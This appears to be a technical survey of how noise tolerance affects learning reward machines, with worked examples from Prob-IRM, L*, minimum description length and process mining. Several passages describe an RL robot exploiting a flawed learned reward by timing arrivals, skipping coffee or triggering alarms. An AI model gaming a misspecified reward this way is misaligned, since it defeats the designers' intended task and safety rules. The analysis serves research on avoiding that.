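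The same search also varied the learning rate, the size of the neural network and other settings of the reinforcement learning algorithm, so a good result can't be credited to the budget alone. The coffee task was also a weak test of the relearning threshold, which determines when the next search for an automaton starts. In an ablation on that task, one search was enough in every case.

The settings transferred well. When only the detectors for the first required events were noisy, Prob-IRM came close to the handcrafted automaton on nearly every task. But each of these tasks always requires the same few events for success, so neither the search nor the transfer tests whether the settings preserve a rare exception.

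Parac and colleagues then varied the budget on the task that requires both coffee and mail. Budgets of 100 and 200 produced automata that were too small, and agents using them did not solve the task reliably. Higher budgets improved performance but increased variation between runs. The default is 3,200, which they describe as the smallest budget at which ILASP, the rule learner, consistently found a solution within its 60-minute limit. The choice thus reflects ILASP's running time as well as the quality of the automata.

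Prob-IRM's length measure helps explain the failures. The robot can collect coffee and mail in either order, and the mail-first route needs at least two edges of its own, with a total length of 6. That is 6% of a budget of 100 but 0.2% of a budget of 3,200. At the low budget, the learner can gain by deleting a route that successful agents use.

Parac and colleagues also scaled the minimum penalty with the budget, so that each budget admitted the same examples. If a designer lowered only the budget, the learner would discard evidence as well as weigh complexity more heavily. In the running example, a distinct dead-end sample needs about four copies to be kept at a budget of 3,200, but it would need 60 at a budget of 200 with the minimum still at 2.

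The coffee-and-mail task is a better test of the relearning threshold because it triggers several searches. With a threshold of 0, the learner searches at every opportunity. With a threshold of 2, it searches only when the automaton typically assigns the true outcome a probability below 13.5%. The choice of threshold made little difference.

Parac and colleagues attribute this to the comparison of scores before each replacement. With that check, an unnecessary search uses computing time but does not install a worse automaton. High thresholds are also less risky than they seem, at least early on. The initial automaton never leaves its start state, so it gives every success a probability of zero. The cross-entropy of such an episode is unbounded, so the first successes should trigger a search at any of the tested thresholds.

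This finding does not apply to a rare event missing from the automaton. Alarm deliveries add only about 0.05 to the average error, too little on their own to start a search at the lowest nonzero threshold tested, 0.5. Even if a search started, the budget would determine whether the alarm branch justified its length.

### Description length instead of a held-out set

A designer with few traces may not want to set any aside for validation, but the learned model's size is not enough to choose a tolerance. An experiment by Gaglione and colleagues illustrates this. They ran their formula learner on 148 samples at three values of κ, the maximum share of misclassified traces, then repeated the runs after flipping up to 5% of the labels in each sample. They compared formula size and running time, but not accuracy on new traces.

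| Cap κ | Timeouts, clean labels | Average size, clean labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Average size, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

A higher cap made the search faster and the formulas smaller, even on clean data, where there were no errors to ignore. Gaglione and colleagues show that if the cap κ is at least the share of wrong labels, the learned formula is no larger than the true one. This bound rules out formulas inflated by noise, but not formulas that omit part of the task.

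The minimum description length principle selects the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the corrections needed where it is wrong. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) applies this principle to rule learning, where overfitting often appears as extra rules that each cover a single noisy example. Such a rule is usually longer than the one correction it saves.

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, describe a simple score of this kind:

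cost = number of literals in the rules + false positives + false negatives

A literal is a single condition or statement in a rule. The score has no tolerance to tune, but it weights one literal the same as one misclassified example. If the alarm branch counts as ten literals, close to its length under Prob-IRM's measure, the score on 1,000 clean traces is the same with or without the branch. With 5% outcome errors, the branch prevents nine disagreements on average, so the learner drops it. With 2,000 traces at the same error rate, it prevents 18 and the learner keeps it. Under a fixed penalty budget, collecting more of the same data would not help.

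Measuring everything in bits removes the arbitrary conversion rate. Suppose the code for an edge specifies its two states and its reading. With four propositions, each edge takes log₂(5 × 4 × 5) ≈ 6.6 bits in a five-state automaton and 6 bits in a four-state one. The seven edges of the full automaton then take 47 bits and the four edges of the smaller one take 24, so the alarm branch adds about 23 bits.

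If a fraction *q* of the *n* outcomes disagree with the automaton, listing the outcomes takes about

*n* × (−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)) bits

With 1,000 traces and 5% outcome errors, the alarm branch reduces *q* from 0.059 to 0.050 and saves about 37 bits, which is more than it takes to describe the branch. It saves only 17 bits at 15% errors and 8 at 25%, so the shortest description leaves it out. With 10,000 traces the savings are ten times as large, so the branch is kept at all three error rates. The criterion adjusts to the noise without a separate estimate of the noise rate, because *q* is estimated from the same data.

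Choosing an automaton by description length assumes that errors are scattered at random. If a detector misfires whenever the robot crosses a certain square, its errors form a regular pattern, and encoding that pattern as a few extra states may take fewer bits than listing the errors as exceptions. The method would then choose an automaton that includes the detector's errors as part of the task.

Sharma and colleagues make the assumptions about noise explicit. Their message-length score has separate error rates for examples the rules accept and examples they reject, and a prior for each rate. In their worked example, the rules accept three examples, two of which are truly positive. The raw accuracy is 67%, but a prior that favors low error rates raises the estimate to 88%. With so little data, the designer's belief about the noise largely determines the result. In their experiments, this score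 performed as well as the simpler one on noisy data and better when examples were few or unbalanced.

Their prior also favours general rules by assigning more bits to properties that hold in fewer cases. In the worked example, a property that accounts for 4 of 16 background facts takes 2 bits, and one that accounted for a single fact would take 4. A safety exception depends on a rare property by definition, so the prior disfavours it.

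Kearns and colleagues prove that any method that chooses a model from its training error and complexity alone, such as minimum description length, must do badly on at least one of two particular types of problem. Multiplying the complexity penalty by a constant factor does not remove this weakness, but choosing the model with a held-out set gives a small error on both types.

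## Tolerance too low: spurious states

Any method of setting the tolerance, including validation, can set it too low. The learner must then treat some detector errors as part of the task. An exact learner such as ISA is the extreme case, and Parac and colleagues note that Prob-IRM becomes ISA if every penalty is infinite. An exact learner can fail because the automaton needed to fit the data keeps growing as errors accumulate, or because no automaton of any size fits.

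### How one false report adds a state

The coffee part of the running example, without obstacles or alarms, needs only three states: start, carrying and goal. Suppose the log contains many office visits at various times with no coffee reading, all unsuccessful. It also contains two real deliveries. In one, the office reading comes right after the coffee reading, and in the other, two blank steps separate them. The three-state automaton fits all these traces.

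In the next episode, the coffee detector fires by mistake, one blank step follows, and the robot enters the office empty-handed. The automaton moves to its goal state, but the episode continues until it times out. The learner now needs an automaton that accepts a delivery after zero or two blank steps but not after one.

The learner adds a state because the first blank step can't lead back to the start state. If it did, the second would have to lead from start back to "carrying", and the automaton would also reward office visits without any coffee reading. Instead, one blank step leads from "carrying" to the new state, where reaching the office earns no reward, and the next blank step leads back. Under this automaton, a delivery counts only after an even number of blank steps.

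The table continues the example.

| Trace added | Blank steps between coffee and office | Outcome | Fewest states that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real deliveries | 0 and 2 | goal | 3 |
| False coffee report | 1 | incomplete | 4 |
| False coffee report | 4 | incomplete | 5 |
| Real delivery | 5 | goal | 5 |
| False coffee report | 6 | incomplete | 6 |

The six-state automaton accepts a delivery only if the number of blank steps before it is 0, 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on. It has four versions of the "carrying" state, three of them spurious.

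Some errors add no states, such as a false report of a delivery after seven blank steps, which the six-state automaton already rejects. But correct traces can now add them. A real delivery after three blank steps contradicts the six-state automaton, and the smallest automaton that fits has seven states.

Such errors can be common. At a specificity of 0.99, false obstacle reports would make about 100 of the 600 goal traces counterexamples to the correct automaton if all 600 resembled the trace analysed earlier.

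### When no automaton fits

The automaton stops growing once a real delivery produces exactly the same readings as a false one, because more states can't separate identical readings. In the example, this happens as soon as the robot really delivers coffee after one blank step. If the learner deletes blank steps, it happens at the first false report.

A detector error on a single square can make it impossible for any reward machine to give the right rewards. Verginis and colleagues suppose that, on their office floor of two rows of five squares, the detectors are right everywhere except on one empty square next to the office, where they report an obstacle. A robot that picks up coffee and crosses this square to reach the office earns a reward, while one that picks up coffee and crosses a real obstacle earns nothing. Both can produce the readings {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office}, so a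 reward machine must give them the same reward.

Other wrong labels are harmless. In a variant of the task, the robot may bring either coffee or water, and the detectors mistake the water for coffee. A valid reward machine still exists because the task treats the two drinks alike. So whether an error rules out every automaton depends on the task as well as the detector.

When a search fails, an exact learner has no easy way to determine whether the problem is impossible or just needs another state, so it allows another state. Verginis and colleagues therefore limit the number of states and the number of stored traces. If the search exceeds the limit, the agent continues with the last valid machine, or with its initial guess if it has never found one. In their experiments on house floor plans, the limits were 4 states and 20 traces.

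This remedy requires a rough idea of how many states the task needs. With a high limit, the learner can waste time searching for machines that don't exist, and in their implementation, searches beyond seven states already took unreasonably long. A low limit can exclude the correct machine, as a limit of four would exclude the five-state automaton with the alarm.

A state limit is also a crude form of tolerance. After a failed search, the agent keeps using a machine that contradicts at least one stored trace. The procedure does not ensure that this trace is the least credible one, so it may be a correct record that arrived after several false ones.

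Even with the limits, the agent that never updated its random beliefs searched for unreasonably long on 12 floor plans. But a random map is far worse than a detector with occasional errors.

### Exact learners in noisy experiments

Corazza and colleagues compared their noise-tolerant method with the exact learner of Xu and colleagues on the mining and crop-farming tasks, running each method ten times per task. When the rewards varied, the exact learner timed out on both tasks. Without the variation, it did as well as the tolerant method, so the timeouts came from the noise rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

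The mining task shows why the search quickly becomes hopeless. If ten deliveries earn ten slightly different rewards, an ordinary reward machine needs at least ten states to produce them, because each state gives one fixed reward for a visit to the market. Corazza and colleagues say that the exact learner tried to infer larger and larger machines, although their plots show rewards, not machine sizes. Their experiment concerns noisy rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about faulty detectors.

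Parac and colleagues tested detector errors directly, using ISA as the learner that ignores noise. On each of three office tasks, they added noise only to the detectors for the first required events.

| Office task | ISA with perfect sensors | ISA at 90% and 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | good | much worse |
| Coffee and mail, then office | good | worse still |
| Four places in order | good | did not converge |

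Prob-IRM had trouble only with the third task at 80% confidence. ISA showed the same decline on two of the three WaterWorld tasks with coloured balls.

On the third and hardest WaterWorld task, which requires four colours in order, ISA failed even with perfect sensors. This contradicts earlier results from ISA's developers. Parac and colleagues attribute this failure to their training set-up, which runs many episodes in parallel and looks for counterexamples only after each batch. ISA then receives all the conflicting traces at once instead of one at a time, and the resulting search times out. The set-up may also have worsened the noisy runs, but it can't fully explain them, because ISA succeeded on the other five tasks with perfect sensors.

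A difference in how the agents chose actions also weakens the comparison. ISA's agent treated every reading as true, whereas Prob-IRM's agent tracked how likely each automaton state was. ISA might therefore have lost reward by acting on false readings even with a correct automaton.

The earlier cut-off test helps separate these explanations. With a cut-off of 0.7, a Prob-IRM agent accepted every report as true, much as ISA does, but its learner could still leave traces unexplained. The agent performed well on the coffee task at 80% confidence, with all three relevant detectors noisy. This suggests ISA's trouble on this task came mostly from having to explain every trace. It is less clear whether ISA's automata grew or its searches found nothing, since the paper gives no state counts for ISA.

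### Random and structured noise in L*

Much better measurements of growth come from a different kind of learner, one that makes queries instead of working from a fixed log. L*, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1987, can query whether the true automaton accepts a particular sequence. It can also propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) generated random automata with about 20 to 60 states and let a faulty device answer the learner's questions. They used a version of L* that adds one state after each counterexample. They measured error by drawing random sequences with an average length of 99 and counting how often two automata, or an automaton and the device, disagreed.

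In one experiment, the device gave the wrong answer for a random share of sequences. The error rates below are averages over 50 automata, and the sizes come from a separate set of 60.

| Wrong answers from the device | Wrong answers from the learned automaton | States learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 67 |
| 0.15% | 0.03% | 77 |
| 0.25% | 0.3% | 95 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 142 |
| 1% | 12.6% | 183 |

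At the lowest noise level, the learner removed most of the errors. At 1% noise, the learned automaton was wrong about twelve times as often as the device it was learned from. The two error rates were equal at a noise level near 0.25% in the first set of automata and somewhat higher in the second.

The results were similar when the device changed individual letters of a sequence before answering, a kind of noise that resembles detector errors more closely. When these changes made about 0.08% of the answers wrong, the learned automaton was wrong on only 0.002% of sequences, but when they made 4% wrong, it was wrong on 22%.

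Ye and colleagues got a different result with structured noise. They gave each letter a number and had the device wrongly accept every sequence whose numbers added up to zero or less. In tests on about 160 automata, the learner made the errors worse at every noise level, even when they affected only 0.025% of sequences. On average, the learned automaton was closer to the faulty device than to the true automaton. The researchers conclude that the learner fits its automaton to noise that follows a rule. A detector that misfires whenever the robot crosses a certain square produces this kind of noise, so demanding an exact fit can be unsafe even when the error rate is low.

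### The tolerance hidden in L*

L* has no explicit setting for ignoring errors, but two features of this version serve the same purpose. Since no one can say for certain whether a proposed automaton is correct, the learner compares it with the device on random sequences and accepts it if they agree on all of them. The number of sequences in round *r* is

*m* = (ln(1/δ) + (*r* + 1) ln 2) / ε

rounded up, with the target error ε and the allowed probability of failure δ both set to 0.005 in the experiments.

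The first test therefore uses about 1,200 sequences. An automaton that disagrees with the device on one sequence in 10,000 passes this test 89% of the time, and the learner then doesn't have to account for the disagreement. The test thus tolerates errors too rare to appear in the sample, even though no one decided to allow them.

The test becomes stricter as the automaton grows. By round 40 it uses about 6,700 sequences. If 0.1% of the device's answers are wrong, even the true automaton has only about a 0.1% chance of agreeing with the device on every sequence. So the test rarely accepts anything, and a limit of 250 rounds usually stops the learning instead. Ye and colleagues chose this limit after observing when the distance from the true automaton stopped changing much. A designer who doesn't know the true automaton can't choose a limit this way.

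These results are probably too favourable for a robot. The device always gives the same answer for the same sequence, even when the answer is wrong, so the learner never sees two identical sequences with different outcomes. The error measure also uses random sequences, so a spurious state that few of them reach hardly affects it, but an agent seeking reward may go to that state on purpose.

### What spurious states do to the objective

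Suppose the coffee detector misses a pickup and the robot then delivers the coffee. The trace shows nine blank steps, an office reading and a success. If no failed visit has the same timing, an exact learner can fit this trace with an automaton that rewards reaching the office on the tenth step, with or without coffee. The robot then has a reason to skip the coffee and time its arrival. Once it tries this and fails, the log contains traces with identical readings but different outcomes, and no automaton can fit them all.

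The agent can learn from a false reward before it visits the spurious state. In the training algorithm used by Verginis and colleagues, each real step also updates the action values for every other automaton state. The agent has not observed a reward for those states, so the algorithm uses the reward that the learned machine predicts.

False failures arise in the same way. If the obstacle detector misses a collision, the episode ends in a dead end on a blank step. The learner can fit this by adding a path on which an ordinary blank step means failure, and the agent then avoids a harmless route. In Prob-IRM's training loop, an episode also ends as soon as the combined probability of the goal and dead-end states reaches 0.5, so such a path could end the episode early and leave the agent with no practice at the later stages of the task.

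Spurious states slow learning even if their rewards are correct. In a 108-square grid with four actions, an agent that stores its action values in a table needs 432 values for each automaton state in which the episode can continue. The correct automaton for the running example has three such states, and three spurious ones would double the table to 2,592 values. Frequent relearning takes additional time.

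A larger automaton is also harder to inspect, and ease of inspection is one of the main reasons to use an automaton. A reader can check a five-state table in a minute. The intended task is much harder to recognize in an automaton that accepts deliveries after 2, 5 or 8 blank steps, and harder still in one with 183 states.

Too little tolerance can weaken a safety rule. The alarm rule needs an edge from "carrying", and the six-state automaton in the example has four versions of that state. The ten alarm deliveries may pass through only two of them. An exact learner does not need to add an alarm edge to the other two, so an alarm that sounds in either of those states may not affect the reward.

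### Signs of too little tolerance

The easiest check is to sort the traces before learning and look for identical readings with different outcomes, including traces that match the beginning of a longer one. One such pair proves that no automaton over these propositions fits the data. The cause may be a detector error or a missing proposition. For example, if the robot had no alarm detector, its alarm deliveries would look exactly like successful ones.

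Other signs appear during or after learning:

- The number of states keeps rising with the number of traces. An automaton for a fixed task should level off, so it helps to compare the results from 250, 500 and 1,000 traces.
- Edges depend on blank steps or on the exact time between events, although timing plays no part in the task.
- Automata learned from different random halves of the log share a core but differ in their other states. Some of these differences may come from rare genuine events that only one half contains.
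- The automaton fits its training traces perfectly but does much worse on held-out ones.
- The agent waits, circles or times its arrival for no reason that a person can see.
- A much smaller automaton gives nearly the same answers. Ye and colleagues saved a copy every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that almost matched the final automaton. At 0.1% noise, this reduced the average size from 67 states to 45 with no loss of accuracy. At 1% noise it removed almost nothing, so the check can miss the worst cases.

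Long searches and timeouts are weaker evidence. Noisier sensors lengthened Prob-IRM's searches on the task of visiting four places, but on one WaterWorld task the searches took a larger average share of the training time with perfect sensors than with noisy ones. ISA's search also timed out on the hardest task, where there was no noise.

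## Tolerance too high: rare events dropped as noise

An automaton learned with too much tolerance is small, easy to read and right about nearly every trace, but it lacks some part of the task that rarely comes up. A designer can often predict from the settings which parts the learner will leave out.

### The break-even rule

Prob-IRM chooses the automaton with the lowest sum of length and penalties. Suppose a branch, meaning a group of states and edges, adds *L* to the length. Let *W*₊ be the total penalty of the examples that the automaton explains only with the branch, and *W*₋ the total penalty of those it explains only without it. Adding the branch changes the score by *L* − *W*₊ + *W*₋, so the branch survives only if

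*W*₊ − *W*₋ > *L*

The rule's penalty does not depend on how serious an event is. A failure that spills coffee and one that injures someone get the same penalty if they are equally common.

In the running example, two of the alarm branch's three edges explain the ten alarm deliveries. One leads from "carrying" to "carrying under alarm", and the other leads from there to the dead end when the robot reaches the office. At 2 for each edge and 1 for each condition, their total length is 6, or about 8 if they need extra conditions to avoid clashing with other edges. The third edge, for hitting an obstacle during an alarm, brings the total to roughly 10. No trace contains such a collision, so the learner omits this edge at any finite budget, and the learned automaton gives no penalty when a robot hits an obstacle during an alarm. Prob-IRM's default settings exclude the edge anyway, because they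 allow only one edge between any two states and a single edge can't represent "office or obstacle".

If the three outcomes share the budget equally, the 200 dead-end traces get a third of it. The ten alarm deliveries are a twentieth of those traces, so they get one sixtieth of the budget. The table assumes perfect detectors, so *W*₋ is zero.

| Penalty budget | Weight of the ten alarm deliveries | Share of dead ends that justifies a length of 8 |
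|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 24% |
| 200 | 3.3 | 12% |
| 400 | 6.7 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2.4% |
| 3,200 | 53 | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 0.24% |

The branch is worth including once the budget exceeds a threshold of 360 to 480, depending on the branch's exact length. When Parac and colleagues tuned the budget, they drew values from a logarithmic scale, about 30% of which lay below that threshold. Their default of 3,200 is well above it.

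The weight of the ten traces depends on the rest of the log. If they were a rare kind of success, they would share their third of the weight budget with about 600 other traces and weigh about 18. If the robot had collided 1,990 times instead of 190, the ten alarm deliveries would weigh 5, and the learner would drop the alarm even though the evidence for it had not changed.

In an ablation by Parac and colleagues, the automaton learner dropped a real part of a task. They switched off the class weights on the coffee task, so that every example counted equally. An agent that acts at random hits decorations more often than it delivers coffee, so the first automaton contained only the rule about decorations. Successes were too rare to justify including a route to the goal. The agent learned to avoid decorations, which made its traces more informative, but it learned more slowly and less steadily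 than with the weights.

### Errors and variety weaken the evidence

With imperfect detectors, *W*₋ is no longer zero. At a specificity of 0.99, about 60 of the 600 successful deliveries contain a false alarm between pickup and delivery. If the learner treated these readings as correct, the alarm branch would explain ten dead ends worth 53 but contradict 60 successes worth 107. A larger budget would not help, because both figures grow in proportion. At a budget of 3,200, the branch is worth including only if false alarms occur in fewer than about 26 successful deliveries, which requires a specificity of about 0.996.

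Prob-IRM samples the readings instead of taking them at face value, but sampling can lose rare events. At the probabilities calculated earlier (65% for a coffee report, 48% for an office report and 5% for an alarm report), only one or two of the 100 samples from the alarm deliveries would keep all three reports. A dead-end sample needs about four copies, so the learner would probably discard this evidence.

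Rare traces can fall below the minimum even when the detectors are perfect. OfficeWorld has eight propositions, including mail and four marked locations, and a robot can pass these places in many orders. If the ten alarm deliveries follow ten different routes, the learner has ten distinct examples, each with its own penalty. At a budget of 1,000 with the minimum still at 2, each weighs 1.7, so all ten are dropped. Together they weigh 17, about twice the penalty for adding the branch. Ordinary deliveries are less affected because the common routes recur.

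### How accurately the noise rate must be known

Under a cap on misclassified traces, the learner can omit any rule that fits into the gap between the noise rate and the cap.

Suppose 5% of the outcomes in the running example are wrong. As calculated earlier, the automaton without the alarm then disagrees with 5.9% of traces on average. Because this is below a cap of 6%, collecting more data makes losing the alarm more certain. The automaton without it passes a little more than half the time with 1,000 traces, about nine times in ten with 100,000, and almost always with a million.

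The learner can also drop several rules at once. With 5% errors and a cap of 10%, it can omit rules that together affect up to 5.6% of traces. For example, it could miss five separate safety rules, each relevant to 1% of episodes, and stay within the cap.

To keep a rare event, the designer must set the cap above the noise rate by less than roughly the event's own frequency. The noise rate therefore has to be known at least that accurately. If someone checks *n* recorded outcomes and finds a share η of them wrong, the standard error of that share is √(η(1 − η)/*n*). Setting two standard errors equal to the event's frequency *f* gives

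*n* = 4η(1 − η)/*f*²

| Outcome-error rate | Traces to check, event in 1% of traces | Traces to check, event in 0.1% of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| 20% | 6,400 | 640,000 |

These figures are minimums. Wrong outcomes hide part of the difference between the two automata, which raises the figure of 1,900 to about 2,300. The cap must also allow for chance variation in the traces used for learning.

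An event that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many checks. But 1,900 traces would contain about 19 alarm deliveries, so a person who checked them all would probably notice the alarm rule long before the noise estimate was accurate enough to keep the rule from being dropped as noise.

Estimating the noise rate from the best-fitting automaton, as Angluin and Laird do, avoids the checking but can still let the learner drop a rare event as noise. If no candidate automaton includes the alarm, the estimated noise rate is 5.9%, and an error tolerance capped at that rate allows the automaton that omits the alarm.

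### Two half-correct automata

In the A-or-B task described earlier, with a budget of 10 and a length of 6 for each edge, the break-even rule removes half of the task. Parac and colleagues follow the learner through the first few episodes, with perfect detectors and an agent that alternates between going left to A and right to B:

1. The agent succeeds at A. This single example carries the whole budget of 10, so an edge of length 6 is worth adding.
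2. The agent succeeds at B, and each example now has a penalty of 5. An edge for B would cost 6 to save 5, so the learner leaves B out. An automaton that accepted only B would have the same score of 11 as the current one, and the learner makes a replacement only if the score improves.
3. The agent succeeds at A again. The automaton explains this, so nothing changes.
4. The agent succeeds at B again. B's penalty rises to 7 and A's falls to 3. The automaton that accepts only A now scores 13, the correct one 12, and the one that accepts only B scores 9. The learner adds B and drops A.

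The agent's next successes at A contradict the new automaton, and the learner eventually switches back. The table counts only traces that contradicted the automaton in use when the agent recorded them.

| Automaton learned | Place accepted | Traces at A | Traces at B | New traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3rd | A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4th | B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
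| 6th | B | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 10th | B | 15 | 19 | 7 |
| 100th | B | 1.24 billion | 1.52 billion | 502 million |

Penalties are whole numbers here, so the learner switches only when the ignored place has at least 55% of the traces, when its penalty rounds up to 6. Its count must then be at least 11/9 times the other place's, so the total number of traces grows by about 22% from one switch to the next.

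The growth is this fast even though Parac and colleagues designed the agent's behaviour to keep contradicting the automaton. They add that trained agents settle into a narrow set of routes, which stabilises the proportions of the examples and makes endless switching even less likely.

Both points, however, concern only the switching. After the switching stops, the automaton still lacks half of the task because it accepts only one of the two places. An agent that settles into a narrow set of routes also stops producing the evidence that could correct the automaton.

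The budget of 10 is artificially small, but a larger budget also limits the number of branches. If alternative branches explain separate groups of traces, each branch needs more than its own length in penalties, and the total penalties can't exceed the budget. For branches of length 6, a budget of 10 therefore has room for one, a budget of 100 for 16, and a budget of 3,200 for 533.

### Why the loss goes unnoticed

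Prob-IRM searches for a new automaton when the average error exceeds a threshold of 0.6, and rare episodes hardly raise that average. Suppose an automaton without the alarm gives the true outcome of an alarm delivery a probability of only 0.001, which is an error of 6.9. If one episode in 100 is an alarm delivery, these episodes add 0.07 to the average. Even if the automaton predicted every other outcome perfectly, alarm deliveries would have to make up almost 9% of episodes to start a search. At 1% of episodes, they could start one only if the automaton gave their outcome a probability below about 10⁻²⁶.

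Detector noise keeps the error from being larger. With perfect detectors, the four-state automaton would assign the dead end zero probability in an episode without a collision, and the error would be unbounded. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step without an obstacle report that the detector missed a collision, which adds up to roughly 0.2% over 20 steps. Prob-IRM therefore treats an alarm delivery as an ordinary failure in which the detector missed an obstacle.

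Even if a search starts, it leaves out an alarm branch that adds more complexity than the data it explains justifies. Omitting the branch also barely changes held-out accuracy or average return, as shown earlier.

The agent's behaviour can make a rare event rarer. If an alarm can start at any moment, a robot that halves the time between pickup and delivery also halves the number of deliveries made during an alarm. In the A-or-B task, an agent rewarded only at A has no reason to visit B.

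The learner can also remove a branch it has already included. Suppose ten successes at B once justified an edge of length 6 at a budget of 3,200, with a third of the budget going to successes. The edge needs about 0.56% of all successes, so if B still has only ten after about 1,800 successes in total, the edge is no longer justified and the next search can remove it.

Prob-IRM's artificial traces are meant to prevent this. When Parac and colleagues switched them off in the four-colour WaterWorld task at 80% sensor confidence, agents learned much more slowly. But the artificial traces preserve only what the automaton already contains, so if the alarm branch is missing, none of them includes an alarm.

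The class weights can increase the influence of alarm deliveries. A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles rarely fails in other ways, so alarm deliveries make up a growing share of its dead ends. If the next 1,000 episodes contained ten more alarm deliveries and 40 collisions, the alarm deliveries would be 8% of recorded dead ends and weigh 85 instead of 53. The higher weight could justify adding a branch that the learner had previously left out, but only once something else started a search.

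### How the reward changes

A missing branch changes what the agent is trained to do. A Prob-IRM agent trains on rewards calculated from the learned automaton:

reward = increase in P(goal state) − increase in P(dead-end state)

When the robot delivers coffee during an alarm, the four-state automaton moves most of the probability to the goal state. The agent receives a reward close to 1, although the true reward is −1. Prob-IRM stores the real outcome with the trace for the next search, but the agent does not train on it.

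Prob-IRM also adds a shaping reward, which is a bonus for getting closer to the goal state. Each state has a potential equal to the number of states in the automaton minus the number of edges on the shortest path to the goal. In the four-state automaton, the potential is 3 for "carrying" and 4 for the goal. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the bonus for moving from "carrying" to the goal is 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96. The agent can receive a total reward of almost 2 for a delivery that is actually a failure.

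The automaton without the alarm also makes the training results look better than they are. If we exclude the shaping reward and assume accurate readings, it records 610 successes and 190 failures in 1,000 episodes, for an average return of 0.42, while the true average is 0.40. If the robot correctly held on to the coffee during alarms, its true average would rise to 0.41, but the average computed with the automaton would fall to 0.41. Training with this automaton therefore discourages the safe behaviour.

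The robot also has no reason to avoid setting off an alarm. If the quickest route to the office ran through an alarmed fire door, the robot could learn to take that route in every episode. Alarms would then no longer be rare, and the average error would rise enough to trigger a new search, but only after the robot had learned to do this.

### Frequency filters in process mining

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that low penalties for infrequent examples risk losing valid but rare behaviour. None of their experiments measures how often Prob-IRM loses a rare safety event. More direct evidence comes from process mining, which infers a model of an organisation's procedures from the events its computer systems record.

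Researchers have good reasons for removing infrequent behaviour. *Discovering Relaxed Sound Workflow Nets using Integer Linear Programming* (2017) shows that exceptional traces can sharply reduce a model's precision, meaning that it allows many sequences that never occurred. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) explains that filtering is usually based on the assumption that a few occurrences are not enough to establish how an activity relates to the others.

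That assumption can be wrong about both rare and frequent events. A few occurrences can be strong evidence, as with the ten alarm deliveries, while frequent activities can be uninformative. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* shows that some frequent activities, which it calls "chaotic", obscure the order of the other activities, yet a frequency filter keeps them.

*Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs Containing Infrequent Behaviour* (Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst, 2013) describes a widely studied filter. Its algorithm, Inductive Miner – infrequent, repeatedly divides a log into smaller parts and looks for a structure in each, first without the filter. If it finds none, it removes every link from one activity to the next that occurs less than *k* times as often as the most common link from the same activity, where *k* is between 0 and 1.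 In the running example, an alarm follows the coffee pickup 10 times and the office follows it 600 times. If the filter is applied, any *k* above 0.017 removes the link to the alarm.

Leemans and colleagues aim for what they call an 80% model, which explains about 80% of the observed behaviour with a much simpler structure. They tested the filter on 12 real logs and measured fitness, which is 1 if the model can reproduce everything in the log. Fitness was 1.000 on every log without the filter. With it, fitness ranged from 0.698 to 1.000 and was below 0.9 on seven logs, but the models were generally more precise. These figures measure how much behaviour the filter removed, but not how much of it was genuine.

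Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven process discovery*, tested this directly with a simulated emergency ward whose true process they knew. It had three unusual but genuine patterns:

- Patients with the lowest triage priority left straight after registration (1.4% of traces).
- Patients with one type of discharge needed an ambulance (4.3%).
- One nurse, Alice, had the X-ray taken before the doctor's visit instead of after it (19.1% of traces involved Alice).

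They generated 100,000 traces and applied the Heuristic Miner, another standard method, with a frequency threshold of 6%. The miner failed to recover the true process even when the log contained no errors. The first two patterns were below the threshold. The third was common enough to pass, but the miner treated the X-ray and the visit as steps that could happen in any order.

Removing the threshold did not solve the problem, because false links quickly appeared when Mannhardt and colleagues added random events to the traces. The filtered model came slightly closer to the truth once a fifth of the traces contained an added event, because the added events happened to make one of the missing links more frequent. The researchers' own method also uses recorded details such as triage priority. It recovered all three patterns, so the log contained enough evidence to keep them, and it worked well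 until about a quarter of the traces contained an added event.

In a smaller comparison with errors in 5% of the traces, the Inductive Miner kept much of the noise and still missed two of the three patterns. The same tolerance can therefore be high enough to drop real patterns but too low to remove the noise.

Mannhardt and colleagues found similar losses in real data. In a log of 100,000 hospital billing cases, their method found six links that were missing from the Inductive Miner's model and from the model the Heuristic Miner produced with the same frequency settings. Each link occurred between 212 and 3,619 times. A hospital employee who worked with the process helped interpret the links and said two were associated with case types used for intensive care. The links involved billing steps, not safety events, but they were genuine and followed clear rules.

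A second log covered about 150,000 traffic fines. One rare link, which occurred 83 times, led from the result of an appeal straight to the end of the case. In most of these cases this was correct because the authorities had dismissed the fine, but in some the fine was still due and the case should have stayed open. A frequency filter would hide both the legitimate exception and the authorities' mistake.

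Process mining logs usually don't include outcomes, so these filters had less information than a learner of task automata, which also receives the outcome of each episode. A penalty budget or a cap uses outcomes only in a limited way, because it gives ten failures out of ten alarms no more weight than ten unrelated failures.

### Frequency filters in specification mining

Specification mining is closer to learning a task automaton, because it produces a finite-state machine that defines correct behaviour. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, recorded how programs use a shared software library and learned an automaton from the traces. They assumed that common behaviour is usually correct, so a tool called the corer removes rarely used parts of the automaton.

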